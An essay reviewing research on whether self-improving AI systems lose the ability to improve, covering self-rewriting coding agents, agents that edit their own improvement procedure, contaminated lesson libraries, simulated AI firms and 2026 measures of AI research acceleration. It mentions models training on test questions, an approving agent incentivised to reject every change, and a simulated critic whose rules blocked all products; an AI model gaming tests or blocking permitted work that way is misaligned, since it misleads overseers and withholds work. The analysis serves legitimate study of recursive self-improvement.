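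The studies of firm age lack this comparison, which gives the same learner a new problem at different points in its life, with equal effort each time. Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly than it once had. The two smallest got worse after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters got worse after the seventh. The largest at first improved by more than 1.5 percent on this measure, because knowing other languages helped, but later declined. The effects were small, but they are a real loss of the ability to improve.

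Larger models lose plasticity later. If P is the number of parameters, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the decline begins after

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77 percent. The formula predicts that it begins after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. That fits a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which 1-billion-parameter models became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent sign of this at 2 trillion. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the formula gives about 81 trillion tokens, but such a model is more than 300 times as large as any they tested.

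The three smaller models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on all eight languages mixed together also lost plasticity, so switching between languages was not the only cause. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of units had become nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse at learning even though its inactive units did not keep increasing, so resetting them may not be enough, and nobody yet has a complete explanation for the loss.

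Stronger resets erase more of what a model knows. *FIRE* (2026) found that partly resetting a language model helped it learn from new text, but that a complete reset was worse than none because it erased everything the model knew. Staff turnover in March's simulation involves the same trade-off between keeping knowledge and staying able to learn. Another remedy, stronger weight decay, keeps a network's parameters small during training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which this made models easier to adapt later but worse at predicting text at the end of their initial training. A developer who compared the models only on text prediction at that point would have chosen the ones that were harder to adapt.

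## AI agents that rewrite themselves, and simulated AI firms

A developer can also improve an AI system without retraining its model. An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as running commands and editing files. The program includes the model's instructions, tools and stored notes, so an agent that can write software can rewrite much of itself. In experiments, such agents have improved far more when they could restart from an archive of earlier versions, including weaker ones.

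### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an AI that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. For most changes nobody can produce such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

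1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and agents with few working offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature, such as a more precise editing tool.
3. The parent writes that feature into its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

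As a simplified example of the first step, suppose an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent with a score of 40 percent and four offspring gets a weight of 8, and one with a score of 20 percent and no offspring gets a weight of 20. The lower-scoring agent is two and a half times as likely to become the next parent.

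After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, up from 20 percent for the first agent. The language model stayed the same, so the gain came from better tools and ways of working, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, to test versions of the system with parts removed.

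| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, partly because each working agent replaced its parent even when it was worse, so mistakes could not be undone. Always going back to the best agent fixed that problem and recovered about 17 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench. The other 10 points came from building on agents that were not the best at the time. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

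This is the furniture shop's problem, in which reaching the best design means going through a worse one first. But the shop depends on its current design for income, whereas a weak agent in an archive only has to be stored and tested. An AI system can therefore explore in a way that few firms could.

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the archive's benefit there. The benefit for newer models is less clear. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to rewrite themselves and take the SWE-bench tests, and OpenAI's o3-mini to take the Polyglot tests. With the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that did best on SWE-bench scored 59.5 percent there, against 19 for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the best agent scored only 36.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 35.6.

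Choosing parent agents by their current scores has the same weakness that Levinthal and Posen found in markets, where early results are a poor guide to later ones. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses this by judging an agent on all its descendants.

### Improving the way it improves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into proposed changes, and the agents cannot alter that procedure. This limit matters less for programming, because an agent that writes better code is also better at rewriting itself. An agent that learned to review scientific papers would not get that benefit.

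Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore put the improvement procedure into the code that the agent can edit. They tested the agent on predicting whether conferences would accept papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Over five runs, the median score rose from 0 to 0.710 on the paper task and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the robot task. Without an archive, the medians were 0 and 0.116. With an archive but a fixed improvement procedure, they were 0 and 0.213.

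The zeros make the gains on papers look larger than they were. The starting agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning the format. The runs without an archive also varied widely, and at least one reached 0.56 on papers.

A second experiment measured the capacity to improve almost directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had agents from these runs build a grader for solutions to olympiad math problems, which none of the agents had worked on before. The improvement procedure stayed fixed during the 50 iterations.

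| What the agent kept from its earlier work | Gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Its way of solving tasks | 0.100 |
| Its improvement procedure | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The model, the new problem and the number of attempts were the same each time, so experience had raised the agents' capacity to improve. Among other things, they had written themselves a program to track scores and a memory to record what had worked. In one note, an agent recorded that a change had made the paper reviewer far too lenient and planned a correction.

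The advantage seems to be mostly speed. In separate runs of 200 iterations, agents that started from scratch reached 0.610 and experienced ones 0.640, a difference that chance could explain. People still chose the tasks, the tests and the rule for picking parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that no system in use has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve, although some of their evidence for plateaus comes from models from 2023 and 2024.

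### Staying with the first strategy

Agents that train other models tend to settle on a strategy before they have any results. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,338 runs in which an agent had ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. It distinguishes changes of strategy, such as switching from worked examples to reinforcement learning, from smaller adjustments, such as fixing a bug or changing a setting. Of 3,557 steps from one training attempt to the next, only 74 (2.1 percent) changed the strategy.

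The first choice of training method depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code usually retrained all of the model's parameters, while OpenAI's Codex CLI usually trained only a small set of them. On one set of competition math problems, scores stayed close to zero, but even the agent that switched most often switched in only about 11 percent of its steps.

Lim and colleagues then gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed its results. With this help, the first agent closed 75 percent of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's own trained version, compared with 49 percent without it. But it followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy. In one case it wrote a program for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

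When a person reviewed the plan before training, the agent accepted a different strategy and then stayed with that one. An instruction to switch partway through worked better. Lim and colleagues copied a run at its midpoint, told the copy to adopt a named alternative, and compared it with the original run over the same remaining time. The copy did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. A general request to reconsider had no effect, because the agent reaffirmed its strategy every time.

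This resembles a competency trap, but the agents chose their strategy before they had practised anything, so practice during the run did not create it. The preference may come from the models' earlier training or from the way developers set up the agents. The agent had not lost the ability to use the new strategy either, since it carried it out well when told to. Staying with a working method can also be sensible when only a few hours remain. The comparison shows that a better strategy was available in three runs, but the researchers picked both the alternative and the moment to switch, so it can't show how often switching would help.

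Adding more agents may not help much if they tend to use the same methods, because their attempts are then closer to a single attempt than to many independent ones. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten frontier models each spent six days training the same base model, and they used similar recipes.

A model's score can also plateau because the test has little room left to show progress, as when the model already solves 98 percent of the problems. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training loop that changes what it measures when the improvement per unit of added data stays below a threshold for several rounds. It first examines the errors in more detail, then moves to harder problems, and finally to related tasks. A firm could similarly check whether its sales figures still measure anything it can improve.

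### Bad lessons that outlive their source

Many agents learn by writing down short lessons, which researchers call skills, and reading them before later tasks. This is close to what March's simulated members do with the handbook. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 50 tasks on a computer's command line and let it add lessons after each of five rounds. An agent that kept every lesson improved at first and then got worse.

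| Round | Lessons, keeping all | Tasks solved | Lessons, after checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Shang and colleagues blame the decline on bad lessons that shape later ones. An agent that has read faulty advice about resolving conflicts between two versions of a program may repeat the fault when it writes a lesson about merging them. Deleting the eight lessons they identified as the sources of harm recovered less than 2 of the 12 points lost since round three. Also deleting everything derived from those lessons recovered almost 7, but an ordinary system keeps no record of which lessons influenced which.

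In the version with checks, a lesson had to have the right format, not worsen results on separate test tasks, and pass a language model's review for invented or contradictory advice. The system then added it only if it improved results when combined with the existing lessons. Some lessons were harmless alone but harmful together, as choices can be on a rugged landscape. Without the check on combinations, the agent solved 64 percent of the tasks instead of 72.

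Much of the decline in the table could be due to chance, because with only 50 tasks the margin of error on each figure is about 15 points either way. On a separate set of 200 simpler tasks, the agent with all 179 lessons still scored higher than one with three handwritten lessons, at 65.5 against 57.5 percent. A developer who had saved the library from round three could go back to it, so the contamination that Shang and colleagues call irreversible is permanent only if the developer tries to repair the library one lesson at a time.

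Other tests support the milder claim that learning from experience can do harm. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that wrong early lessons could keep lowering later performance, and that a small library the agent could repair worked better than many separate entries. *S³Gym* (2026) let models practise seven text-based games and judge their own play, then tested them under stricter conditions. Training on this experience greatly improved performance in some games and severely reduced it in others.

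### When more flexibility makes learning impossible

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, proved that a system's own reasoning can lead it to change itself so that it can no longer learn. Learning here means that good results on a limited number of examples reliably carry over to new ones. This is guaranteed if and only if the capacity of the set of models the system could turn itself into stays below some fixed limit. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns those models could fit.

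For example, suppose a system has 20 emails labeled as spam or not, and considers rules that are no better than coin tosses. Each rule has about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right. If the system can choose among only 16 such rules, one is very unlikely to get a perfect score by luck, so a perfect score is strong evidence that a rule is better than a coin toss. If it can choose among a million independent ones, there is about a 61 percent chance that at least one will get a perfect score by luck. A system that keeps adding rules will eventually find one that fits, and a perfect fit is then no evidence that the rule will classify the next email correctly.

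Each expansion can look worthwhile at the time because it improves the fit. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data and keeps capacity under a fixed cap. The requirement to improve results on separate data resembles the checks that worked for Shang and colleagues.

This is the clearest theoretical example of self-improvement destroying the ability to improve, but it covers the worst case. Large neural networks can often memorize their training data and still do well on new data, so a system that passes the limit loses a guarantee but may not fail. The theorem also assumes that all examples come from one unchanging source, so it doesn't cover a changing world.

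### Simulated firms

Researchers have also built whole companies out of AI agents to study how an organization behaves over simulated decades. Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, ran simulated firms through nine technology eras between 1990 and 2040. In each era, three departments proposed strategies, a critic challenged them, and a chief executive decided what the company would become. A judge then scored the decision and added lessons to a "playbook" for the next era. For the first six eras, the judge scored decisions against what really happened.

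In all 24 historically scored eras, across four runs, the judge rated the firm's recognition of the coming change higher than its choice of what to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In 1996, for example, one firm's research memo proposed ranking web pages by what people click on. The board instead built an exchange for business documents, which suited the company's existing assets, and ended the ranking project in 1998. Kodak also forecast the end of film long before it found a way to replace the income.

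Part of this gap may come from the design of the simulation. Three departments each proposed two strategies, so the firm had six chances to name the right technology but only one chance to choose it. If each proposal had an independent 30 percent chance of being right, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time, while a board that picked among them at random would be right 30 percent of the time. Even a firm with no attachment to its old business would then show a gap.

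One firm never shipped a product. In every era its critic set numerical conditions, such as stopping unless three of ten managers confirmed a problem, and the board adopted them all. The firm spent fifty simulated years running small manual trials. It still had the highest average score in the historical eras, because the scoring rewarded caution and did not measure whether the company had reached a valuable market. Its playbook contained only lessons about how to test ideas. The other three firms, whose playbooks included lessons about markets, changed their business in every era.

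Four runs are too few to show that the critic or the playbook caused any of this. The same model played both the firm and the judge in each run, and the later runs probably had access to records of the first. The models' training data also covered the history they were supposed to predict. Scores rose over the eras, as they would if the firms were learning, but they tended to be higher where the judge detected more use of knowledge from after the era being simulated. Ghosh points out these problems and proposes using invented histories and real events from after the models were trained instead.

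*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of known history by simulating an online shop in an invented market with customers and competitors. Advertising there can lose money at first and pay off later by making a product easier to find. Agents with explicit long-term guidance kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns. The bakery owner with a one-month record gets the same decision wrong. The agents' behavior suggests that short-sightedness in an AI firm can depend on its instructions, which are much easier to change than staff habits.

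### Differences between models

Some of the evidence that language models explore poorly is already out of date. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models from 2024 on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average. GPT-4o found 35 and a smaller model found 9, but o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, found 177.

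Making the other models' choices more random helped only moderately. They tried more new combinations, but most of these produced nothing. People and o1 also favored elements that were likely to lead to many further discoveries. A model therefore needs some variety in its choices to explore at all, but variety alone is not enough to explore well.

More recent models still differ in how long they keep adapting. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), each model ran a simulated software start-up for 500 days, beginning with $1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became more passive once it had built up cash, as Cyert and March would expect of a firm meeting its target. It lost all its customers partway through. Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the simulation and kept a smaller number of customers throughout. Both finished their best runs with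 more than $1 million. A simple program following fixed rules did better than every model, so continual adaptation was not enough to run this company well.

It is also unclear whether the newest models would stay with their first strategy as Opus 4.6 did. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 in preliminary runs but left them out of the main experiments. Some models' results varied widely between runs, and others contaminated the results, for example by training on the test questions.

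## Which causes of decline carry over to AI systems

A cause of decline carries over from organizations to AI systems only if AI systems also have what it depends on. Cannibalization, for example, depends on having existing sales to lose. The table compares seven causes from the cases so far.

| Cause | What it requires | Case that shows it | Do AI systems meet the requirement? | What would counter it |
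|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster feedback from exploitation | Refinement pays sooner and more reliably than new methods | Photography firms that adopted process management | Yes, especially where a program can mark answers at once | Longer trials, and rewards for solving unsolved problems |
| Skill locked into one method | Practice improves only the method in use | Illinois banks with old experience of competition | Yes for a single model, but saved copies keep earlier abilities | Restarting from an earlier version, or ordering a change of method |
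| Interdependent parts | The value of one part depends on the others | Ford's Model T | Yes, in an agent's code and its stored lessons | Separate modules, and tests of several changes together |
| Convergence of beliefs | Everyone learns from one source, with little outside evidence | March's simulated organization | Yes when models train only on their own text | Real data, outside tests and independently trained models |
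| Dependence on current customers | Income comes from people who don't want the new product | Seagate and its 3.5-inch drive | The model doesn't, but its developer may | A separate unit that looks for other customers |
| Cannibalization | The new product takes sales from the old one | The change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives | The model doesn't, but its developer may | Competition, or a separate unit |
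| Members with separate interests | Those who would lose from a change can block it | Olson's interest groups | Only if agents have different goals and can block each other | Shared goals, or compensation for the losers |

Fast feedback, locked-in skill, interdependent parts and converging beliefs can cause decline in anything that learns from its own results, including an AI system with no owners, wages or customers. Experiments have already produced versions of these problems in AI. Reinforcement learning narrows a model to methods that are already rewarded. Lessons that are harmless on their own can harm an agent when combined, and models trained repeatedly on their own text produce less varied text.

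Pressure from existing customers and fear of cannibalizing existing products can hold back the companies that build AI, but not the language models themselves, which have no old product to protect. Google, for example, had a profitable search business when it was deciding whether to release a chatbot.

AI agents could develop separate interests even if they are copies of one model. Suppose one agent proposes changes to a developer's training code and another has to approve them. One change in ten succeeds and is worth $1 million, and each failure costs $50,000, so the developer gains $55,000 on average from each attempt. If the developer penalizes the approving agent for failures and gives it no credit for successes, that agent does best by rejecting everything. If the developer notices the problem, it can fix it by changing the agent's rewards, which is much easier than taking a tariff away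 from steelmakers.

### Hanson's argument about rot

Robin Hanson makes a much broader claim on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that complex systems decay because they adapt, mainly because adaptation leaves their parts dependent on one another. A chair decays because its materials do, and its owner can replace them. A firm or a large program changes its own design to suit new conditions, and these changes rarely produce separate parts that someone could later replace. Hanson's examples include animals, software, firms, empires and legal systems, and he treats the innovator's dilemma as the same decay in product design. He also includes machine learning, because systems already trained in one domain are usually harder to train in a very different one.

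Hanson explains the mechanism in *Rot*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard. Programmers divide software into modules so that they can change one without changing the rest. But a new requirement usually means changing several modules to match each other, and after that, anyone who changes one has to change the others too. Suppose a program has 20 modules and each update links another pair. After 10 updates, a change to one module directly affects one other on average. After 100, it affects ten. The updates make the program harder to change usefully, even though its files don't wear out and could stay identical for a century if nobody edited them.

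In the NK model, a firm loses its capacity to improve only if its choices come to depend on each other more as it ages. The model gives no reason to expect this, but Hanson's argument would supply one.

Programmers can slow the decay by refactoring, or simplifying a program's structure without rewriting most of its code. Hanson says that refactoring works less well each time and that people eventually throw away nearly all software and start again. Code can last for decades if its surroundings don't change. His example is a matrix library, which can last because mathematicians have no reason to redefine a matrix.

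Hanson sees one clear exception to his rule. Generalist species seem to stay adaptable however often they adapt. If every species became less adaptable as it adapted, life would have lost most of its ability to adapt by now, and the species alive today would all descend from a few that had stayed unchanged in very stable places. Hanson says the history of life doesn't look like this. Specialized species do seem to die out more easily, and a beetle adapted to the desert would cope worse with a jungle than its generalist ancestor would.

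He doubts that evolution has produced a way to prevent decay without large sacrifices, because the same method would have stopped individual animals from aging. He thinks it more likely that surviving species have always had to give up a lot to stay adaptable. Others may have avoided that sacrifice, done well for a while and then died out. He concludes that people who imagine a superintelligent mind improving itself forever "have not sufficiently considered system rot."

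A commenter on Hanson's blog argued that "software rot" doesn't exist and that the real problem is technical debt, the extra work later caused by quick changes made without proper testing, documentation or design. The distinction matters because "rot" sounds inevitable, whereas careful programmers could avoid technical debt.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire raised a stronger objection, which Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?* Linux began as a way to run Unix, an older operating system, on one type of personal computer. After decades of changes, it runs Android phones and much of the internet, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was. He accepts that some companies are replacing Oracle's database, which Oracle did not originally design for thousands of servers, but he says the database has not become worse.

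Hanson answered by separating a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without changing the rest, and architecture is everything else. He argued that Linux could keep growing because its core architecture suited a stable problem. An architecture gets harder to change as people fit more content to it.

This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless someone identifies the architecture in advance. Otherwise, Hanson can explain any old system that stays flexible by saying that its architecture never had to change. Lemire's Oracle example also shows that "rot" can mean either that a program has become harder to improve or that its surroundings have changed while it stayed as easy to improve as before. Callard raised a similar doubt about universities, which existed for centuries before their bureaucracies began to grow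 quickly around 1970. That timing suggests an outside cause more than a natural life cycle. Hanson replied that universities had taken on more duties, which brought more procedures.

The experiments on AI partly support Hanson. Language models trained on one language after another eventually learned new ones more slowly, but the largest models learned them faster at first. The agents in *Hyperagents* improved faster on an unfamiliar problem after working on other tasks. Adapting can therefore increase a system's capacity to improve, at least for a while.

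### Copying, rollback and retraining

The best reply to Hanson is that AI developers can easily get what an economy gets by replacing its firms. They can save a model before each change and restore it if the change does harm. They can run many variants at once and keep the best. They can also train a new model from scratch on the original data, free of any damage the old network had accumulated.

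Hanson's own predictions fit this reply. In his first book, he imagined a future economy of "ems," human minds copied into computers. He guessed that an em would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and that its owners would replace it with a copy of a fresh scan of a young human, so the supply of minds would last even though each mind decayed. The replacement would lack the old em's experience, though. Similarly, an AI developer who returns to an earlier version loses whatever the system has learned since, unless someone passes it on in another form.

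Rollback also works only if someone notices the damage. Falling test scores revealed the damage in Shang and colleagues' agent, but a developer who measured only how well a model predicts text could miss that the model had become harder to adapt.

Running more copies doesn't help with a blind spot they all share. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that an independently trained model can spot a certain flaw in the training code. With a hundred copies of one model, the chance that any of them can spot it is still 40 percent, because they all have the same abilities. With five independently trained models, the chance that at least one can spot it is 92 percent. The similar recipes in *RSI Arena* suggest that even models from different companies may not be fully independent.

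Retraining takes a lot of computing power. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, cites an estimate that staff accounted for only 18 percent of the cost of training such a model. Most of the rest went on hardware. The exact share is probably out of date, but a laboratory with a huge number of AI researchers would still have limited computing power for testing their ideas.

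Retraining also takes time, which limits how fast a self-improving system can improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time that one round of improvement takes the generation time. In a simple model by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed and halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

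That result no longer holds if a generation has a minimum length. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then multiplies by 16 each year, which is extremely rapid growth but never infinite. Developers could shorten the generation time by updating an existing model instead of training a new one, but they would give up the surest cure for loss of plasticity.

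### One model, a line of models or a laboratory

Whether an AI system loses the ability to improve depends partly on what counts as the system. A single network can lose this ability through long training, but a line of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, can avoid the loss if each new model starts with fresh parameters. Hanson's exception for species is similar, because animals age while the species stays adaptable.

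But each new model usually inherits its predecessor's training code, data and tests, and these are the kind of large, interconnected software that Hanson expects to rot. A flaw in any of them can survive every retraining. If a laboratory judges all its models on problems whose answers a program can check, each new model will have much the same strengths and weaknesses as the last. The laboratory's managers can change the tests, but they must also beat competitors and satisfy customers, so they can fall into the same traps as other firms.

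OpenAI's record shows why the choice of unit matters. A language model is first pretrained to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports this loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code for the company's models since GPT-3.5.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart.

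Although pretraining had stalled, OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that had more reinforcement learning. On a general measure of capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, although their pretraining loss was almost equal.

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the jump in 2026, but acknowledges that it is a guess based on public information. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power it had not yet exploited. If the guess is right, OpenAI never lost the ability to improve its pretraining, even though its results barely changed for years. AI may also have done some of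 the research behind the jump.

Part of the jump could also come from how OpenAI measured it. The test sample was small, and during the period OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Two broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggest the mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

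### The pace of progress in late 2026

METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

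The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

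Progress is slower, or at least harder to see, where nobody can check answers automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The theory of exploitation predicts this pattern, because these fields give the quickest and clearest feedback. The pattern doesn't show that models are getting worse at anything else.

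OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks make AI look much more capable than it is in real research. He compared the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measure. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Ratios this large are a strong reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour time horizon can do 27 hours of any research job.

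METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI's own help probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

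Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed within weeks or he was counting contributions that were not included in the October measures.

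### What a closed loop might do differently

These figures are strong evidence that AI progress has not stalled, but they describe laboratories where people still choose the goals, the data and the tests, and can abandon a method that has stopped working. In a closed loop, the AI system would have to do all of this itself.

Lim and colleagues' agent rarely changed its strategy unless a person told it to. A laboratory with many such agents could make rapid progress as long as its staff kept choosing new directions, but without the staff, the agents might spend months refining the first method they tried.

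Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. With a fixed amount of computing power, progress can keep accelerating only if better AI supplies more research labor, the extra labor increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks recent evidence greatly strengthens the case that better AI supplies more labor. He also thinks a doubling of Anthropic's pace rules out the view that limited computing power had already made extra labor nearly useless. But computing power could become a bottleneck later, and he concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating.

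A self-improvement loop can also fade without any loss of ability. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making its products and pays $5 million for a process that is 3 percent more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the manufacturer needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. Its engineers may be as good as ever, but their work doesn't pay for enough new research to keep the loop going.

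*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a model that shows how rapid growth can hide a weak loop. AI does all the research, C is the amount of computing power, and A is how efficiently the AI uses it. The growth rate of A is then

δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps when some of their work overlaps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power is fixed, growth speeds up only when λ is greater than β.

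Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6. Each time A doubles, the growth rate falls by about 13 percent if computing power stays the same. But if the developer quadruples its computing power over the same period, the growth rate rises by about 52 percent. Progress would accelerate, even though the loop would slow down without the additional computing power.

The model also treats δ as constant. It represents a shortage of new ideas through β, whereas Hanson's rot would be a fall in δ as the system ages. None of the 2026 figures measures δ separately, so they can't show whether it is falling. They also can't show that a closed loop would decay. Automated experiments and proof checkers could correct such a system without people, and human researchers may be slowing progress by taking longer than AI would to make decisions.

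A direct test would hold computing power fixed and let a system choose its own data, tests and strategy over several generations. Each generation would then apply the same effort to an unfamiliar problem of similar difficulty. Running this test with the most capable models could be dangerous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided because of uncertainty about whether an AI system's goals match what people intend.
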